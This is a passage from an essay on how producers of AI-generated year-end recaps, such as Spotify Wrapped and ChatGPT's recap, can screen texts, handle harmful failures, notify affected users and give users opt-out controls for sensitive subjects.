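If each summary is generated when the user opens it, the producer can't check the whole batch beforehand, because most of it doesn't exist yet. The producer can still test a pilot set and run an automated judge on each text as the model writes it, but, as in a chat, there is no time for a person to read it. Searching for similar failures later is also more sensitive, because the texts are in private conversations. OpenAI's material was already riskier than Spotify's, because people tell a chatbot about illnesses and divorces as well as their taste in music.

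A producer could combine the better parts of both approaches by generating and screening every story in advance, releasing them in stages, and showing each one only when the user chooses to open it. The main drawbacks are that the producer can't launch to everyone at once and spends money on stories that go unread. These drawbacks seem acceptable for text that could insult people or expose their secrets.

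### Stopping and repairing

Suppose a batch with 1,400 severe failures launches everywhere at once, and a different 10% of users open all their stories in each of the first few hours. After an hour, 140 people have seen a severe failure, and about seven have reported it. If the team needs another hour to confirm a report and turn the feature off, 280 people will have seen a severe failure, and the other 1,120 will be spared.

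The repair then has several steps:

1. **Turn the feature off.** The switch should work from the producer's servers, without an app update. Separate switches for each story type and language allow the team to stop one part and leave the rest running. The app must also stop showing copies saved on users' phones.
2. **Keep the evidence.** The team needs the text, the data behind it, the versions of the model and prompt, and a record of who opened it. It should restrict access to this material and delete it when the investigation ends.
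3. **Search for similar failures.** Spotify's text patterns can find repeated wording, but an insult may take many forms. A judge can reread the batch with the confirmed failure as an example.
4. **Delete in bulk.** Affected users get the fallback at once. As in screening, the team should remove too much when in doubt.
5. **Fix the cause and regenerate.** The new stories go through every gate again. If the data can't be fixed in time, the fallback stays.
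6. **Tell the people affected.** If someone has not opened the story, the team can replace it without comment. Anyone who has opened it should get a short notice.
7. **Add a test for the cause.** After a time-zone fault, for example, the team could create artificial listeners whose sessions cross midnight in different places and check the chosen day for each. It should also add the confirmed failures to the set it uses to measure the judge's sensitivity.

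Chatbot companies need to take many of the same steps, but they can often restore an older version for everyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, whereas a recap's producer has to repair the individual texts.

The notice should match the harm. A wrong artist count needs only a short note beside the corrected figure. An insult needs an apology that does not repeat it. If a story exposed private information, the notice should state what the story revealed and who could have seen it. The person exposed may be someone other than the user. A vague message about "an issue with some recaps" would leave people unsure whether they need to do anything.

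Google adds a question to its launch checklist only if there is good evidence that it matters, ideally from a past launch disaster. This keeps the list short enough for people to follow. A yearly recap especially needs a record of past faults, since the engineers who remember last year's may have moved to other teams.

None of these steps can undo a user's first reading of a summary. Deleting the summary removes the producer's copy, but the user remembers the insult and may have a screenshot. Wrapped encourages people to share their results, so friends may have copies too. Fable withdrew its summaries within days, but the remark about "the occasional white author" remains in newspaper archives. A correction may also reach fewer people than the screenshot did. Fast repair therefore reduces the number of people harmed, but it doesn't justify tolerating a higher rate of failures that hurt people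 as soon as they read them.

### Opt-outs and sensitive subjects

Many controls require users to act before they know what a recap will contain. Spotify does not count Private Mode streams, or songs and playlists that listeners have excluded from their Taste Profile (the record it uses to personalise the service), towards eligibility for Wrapped. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) warned readers that they had to make exclusions ahead of time and could not edit the results. A listener who played one album throughout a divorce is unlikely to have thought of excluding it from a recap in December.

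OpenAI's recap leaves out Temporary Chats, and users can delete past conversations or turn memory off. The recap requires both memory settings to be on, which protects people who have refused them. But having them on is weak evidence that someone wants a recap, because people may keep memory on so that ChatGPT remembers their job or their diet. OpenAI also trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive details, such as health information, unless a user asks it to. However, the recap draws on past chats as well as saved memories, so this training may not keep an illness out of the recap.

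Neither company's page gives the share of users who change these settings. The best evidence on whether people use controls comes from social media. Few of the Facebook users whom Pinter and colleagues interviewed actively used the unfriend or block features. Bejar describes a much better result at Facebook before 2015, when his team redesigned the questions that teenagers answered after asking for help with an upsetting post. At first, 11% of users aged 13 and 14 completed the process. By the end, 82% of users completed a longer version that asked what had happened and how they felt, in language tested with teenagers.

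The later version also covered more kinds of problem, so this was not a controlled experiment, and it measured only people who had already asked for help. Still, the result suggests people will use a control that appears when they need it and describes their problem in familiar words.

The main controls should be in the recap itself. Before the first story, it can ask whether the user wants to look back at all, as Meyer suggested, and let them leave out certain months, people or artists. Each story can have a button that hides it immediately. Health, religion, pregnancy and similar subjects should stay out unless the user asks for them, since few people will search the settings to turn off a topic they don't expect to see. A user who hides a story about the day of a funeral shouldn't have to explain why, or see it again the following year.
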